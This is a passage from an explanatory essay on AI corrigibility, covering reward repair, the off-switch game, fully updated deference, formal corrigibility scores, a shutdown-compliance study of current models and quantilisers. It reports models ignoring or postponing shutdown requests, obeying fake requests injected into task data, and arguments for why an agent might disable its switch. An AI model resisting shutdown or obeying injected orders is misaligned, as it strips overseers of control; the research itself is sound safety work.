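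Later methods show the designer more cases. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each environment, and a program infers a single true reward from them. The system in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) proposes new environments to the designer, chosen to help reveal the true reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty (2025) start with a flawed reward and learn a correction from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Correcting the reward at a few points can be enough, and in their tests this took far fewer choices than learning a reward from scratch. A designer who watched the boat circle could correct the reward this way, but the method still depends on people recognising bad behaviour when they see it.

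### Assistance games and the off switch

In an assistance game, a human and a robot are both rewarded for achieving the human's goal. Only the human knows the goal, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use a small game of this kind in *The Off-Switch Game* to study whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait for an answer, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +1 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −1, acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A human who knows the action's value will allow it if it is good and press the switch if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

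"The Off-Switch Game" proves that a robot never loses by letting a human who always chooses correctly decide whether its action goes ahead, and that it gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The human's decision is valuable for the same reason a calculation can be, because it gives the robot information that might change its choice.

Human mistakes weaken this result. Let p be the robot's credence that the action is good, and suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e. Acting at once is worth 2p − 1 and waiting is worth p − e, so waiting is better than acting only if

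p < 1 − e.

The robot leaves the switch alone only while it trusts the human's judgement more than it trusts the action. If the human is right 90% of the time and the robot is 95% sure the action is good, the robot's expected payoff is 0.90 for acting and 0.85 for waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the trade-off is similar. Sometimes the robot should ignore the human. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

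*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will keep its off switch working only if it is uncertain. But according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain asks the human so often that it is of little use.

A robot can also be uncertain about the goal and still leave the human no way to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. After two blocks, the person can place a block at the side, which fits either shape, or on top, which fits only the second. The robot assumes that the person chooses as if building alone. On that assumption, someone who wants the first shape always uses the side, and someone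 who wants the second uses it half the time, so a block at the side only doubles the odds of the first shape. If the robot's credence in the first shape was 0.2, it rises to 1/3, and the robot completes the second shape. The robot also completes the second shape if the person puts the block on top, so a person who wants the first shape has no move that leads to it.

Their remedy is a robot that expects people to choose informative moves. A person who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants the first. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough for a certain class of games, but in general, computing the best strategy for an assistance game is intractable. Approximate methods can handle much larger games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant for the game Minecraft that has to allow for about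 10⁴⁰⁰ possible buildings. The assistant contributed about 27% of the structure when working with a simulated person on buildings it had not seen in training.

### When the system can find out for itself

Suppose the uncertainty about the action is logical. A client has listed everything a reorganisation must achieve, but finding out whether a plan achieves it takes a long calculation. The system's credence that the plan is good is 0.6, as before. If the system can do the calculation without error and without using time or other resources, it can carry out the plan when it is good and drop it otherwise. This has an expected value of 0.6 without any help from the client, so deferring no longer has an advantage.

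Real systems make mistakes, and their calculations use resources. If a system's answer is wrong with probability s and the calculation reduces the payoff by c, working alone is worth 0.6 − s − c, while asking a client who errs with probability e is worth 0.6 − e. The system does better by asking only if e is less than s + c. As systems improve, s and c fall, but the client's error rate need not fall with them.

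The same thing can happen with empirical uncertainty if the system has other ways to learn what people want, such as reading their writing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot can learn about its objective only from the human at the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn its objective from that source and then decide for itself.

A system that is unsure what people want has a reason to defer to them now. But it may do better by staying switched on, learning what it can from their behaviour, and then acting on its conclusions. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off before it has finished learning. This is the problem of fully updated deference, which *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes as a response by MIRI to the research programme of CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.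 Uncertainty that no evidence could remove doesn't solve the problem, because the system will average over it and act as if the average were its fixed objective.

A system that correctly learns what people want doesn't need an off switch, and it can learn this if the right objective is among the candidates it starts with and its assumptions about how behaviour reveals people's wishes are accurate. Otherwise, learning more may make it confident of something false. Suppose it becomes 99% sure that an action is good and thinks people judge such actions correctly 90% of the time. If a good action is worth 1, a bad one −1 and no action 0, then acting is worth 0.98 and waiting for people's judgement is worth 0.89. The system therefore acts and regards any attempt to stop it as a mistake, so the switch fails even when the action is bad and people need to stop it.

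A fully updated agent has drawn every conclusion that its evidence supports, so it would have to be logically omniscient. A bounded agent always has calculations left to do, which gives it some reason to keep asking. But it can stop deferring before it finishes updating, as soon as it becomes more confident in an action than in the people judging it. Uncertainty about the objective might therefore work as a temporary safeguard while people are still the better judges of what they want. The agent's designers don't have to foresee every outcome, but they must foresee the range of things people might want and how people's behaviour relates to their wishes.

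### Wishes that people have not yet formed

Another reply is that often the answer doesn't exist yet, so the system cannot learn it in advance. A couple planning a wedding may have no preference between two venues until they have visited both and talked about it. Even a logically omniscient assistant couldn't deduce their choice from what they already want. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) notes that ordinary assistance games leave such cases out, because in those games the user has a single fixed goal from a list known in advance. In the paper's own version, goals can appear and change during a conversation.

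The assistant might still predict the couple's decision accurately, and it could then act without asking. The reply therefore works only if the couple also value making the decision themselves. Suppose that deciding for them reduces the value of a good choice from 1 to 1 − d. An assistant with perfect predictions and a credence of 0.6 that a booking is good gets 0.6 × (1 − d) by acting alone. If the couple would make a mistake 10% of the time, asking them is worth 0.5, so asking is better whenever d is more than 1/6.

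This gives even a perfect predictor a reason to ask, but d is now part of the objective, and designers can get it wrong. An assistant rewarded for satisfying people's decisions also has a reason to influence those decisions. In the 2025 design, the reward is the number of current goals that the assistant satisfies, so it could score well by encouraging people to adopt many easy ones. The reply also offers no protection on matters that the system believes, perhaps wrongly, people have decided.

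### Deference as a separate requirement

Designers can make deference a separate requirement instead of relying on uncertainty. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. A system will usually achieve less of almost any goal if it is shut down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) quotes Russell's remark that "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Corrigibility therefore has to be designed deliberately.

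In 2015 Soares and three colleagues set out five criteria for a corrigible agent with a shutdown button. The agent must shut down when people press the button, and it must not stop them from pressing it or cause it to be pressed. Any agents it builds must also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it must pursue its ordinary goal.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes giving an assistant five scores, in order of priority:

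1. Deference: it waits for approval before acting.
2. Access to the switch: it doesn't change the chance that the switch works.
3. Truthfulness: every sentence it produces is true.
4. Low impact: its actions leave a chosen set of other goals about as achievable as before.
5. Usefulness: it does its task well.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights large enough that no gain in usefulness can make up for a significant loss on the others. Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy is to wait, keep the switch working, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects, even if the human is a poor judge. The assistant's waiting does not depend on expecting the human to know better, so it has no reason to stop waiting when it becomes better informed, which is an advantage over the off-switch game.

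The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. Let γ be the weight the assistant gives to the next round relative to the present one. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weighted maximum scores. The margin for low impact is smaller than the fourth weight, and that sum is more than four times the fourth weight, because the first three weights are larger. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. Even then, the upper bound on the probability of failure grows quickly with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.1, each extra round multiplies it by about ten, for a given error in the learned scores.

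In a discussion of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a reader objected that an agent unsure about the future would spend all its effort on the first priority. Nayebi replied that the four safety scores apply only to the present step, so planning ahead doesn't bring them into conflict with the task. The reader accepted this but thought it would be hard to build an AI that is that short-sighted about the scores.

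Nayebi also proves that an assistant can be corrigible and still do harm. The single-round proof that people benefit on average assumes that the human switches the assistant off whenever the expected result is worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average. A bounded overseer often can't meet the first condition, because recognising a harmful plan requires working out its consequences. The truthfulness score doesn't solve this, since an assistant could win approval by selecting which true statements to make.

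The designers no longer have to foresee everything people value, but each rule can have consequences they didn't expect. If the low-impact score doesn't cover vases, the robot can still break one. If it covers stored files, the assistant may never propose deleting any, even when its user wants an empty disk. Meeting the formal criteria doesn't rule out such surprises. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that provably satisfies all five of the 2015 criteria and a sixth, but in one case is still less corrigible than its designer wanted.

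### Telling current models to stop

Even an instruction to stop when told leaves open who may give the order. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven recent models responded to shutdown requests inserted into recorded programming sessions. The 63,000 tests used 50 sessions from each of three collections, with six wordings of the request and ten positions in each session. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the trusted operator.

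The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of benchmark tasks (SWE-bench Verified), 3.6% on another (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% on sessions recorded from real developers. Biyani and colleagues also ran smaller tests without signatures, and others in which they hid a fake request in data that the model read during its task. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Failed to comply, signature available | Failed to comply, no signature | Obeyed a fake request |
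|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably also tended to obey fake ones, so some of the apparent disobedience may have been reasonable suspicion. Most models did better when they could check signatures, but in the developer sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

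Some models misinterpreted the request. When told to stop because it had used 95% of its budget, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In another test, it confirmed a scheduled shutdown but postponed it to submit a finished repair. These cases look more like putting the task first than trying to survive, though a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour. The models gave no reason in about half of the SWE-bench failures. The count also includes some harmless confusion, as in the 18.5% of developer-session failures where the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

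### Limits on optimisation

A system that searches less hard for high scores is less likely to find outcomes that its objective scores too highly. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. They argue that training never produces a system that satisfies its objective exactly, and that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. But this uncertainty also makes it hard to know where to set the limit.

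Simon's satisficing is one kind of limit, but the first plan that meets the standard may be harmful. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative called a quantiliser. Its designers choose a source of options they consider fairly safe, such as the ways people ordinarily do a task. The system ranks these options by its objective and picks at random from the top fraction, q. Suppose that one option in a million is harmful and that the objective wrongly ranks all the harmful ones at the top. A system that maximises the objective will always choose a harmful option, while a quantiliser with q set at 1% will choose one only once in 10,000 times.

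More generally, a quantiliser does at most 1/q times as much harm on average as choosing at random from the same source. This holds whatever is wrong with the objective, so designers don't have to foresee which outcomes it overrates. But they need to know how safe the source is and how often the system will choose. Over 10,000 independent choices, a one-in-10,000 risk per choice gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful choice. The limit also reduces what the system can achieve. A quantiliser that picked from the best 1% of what mathematicians ordinarily write would almost certainly not have settled the invariant subspace problem.
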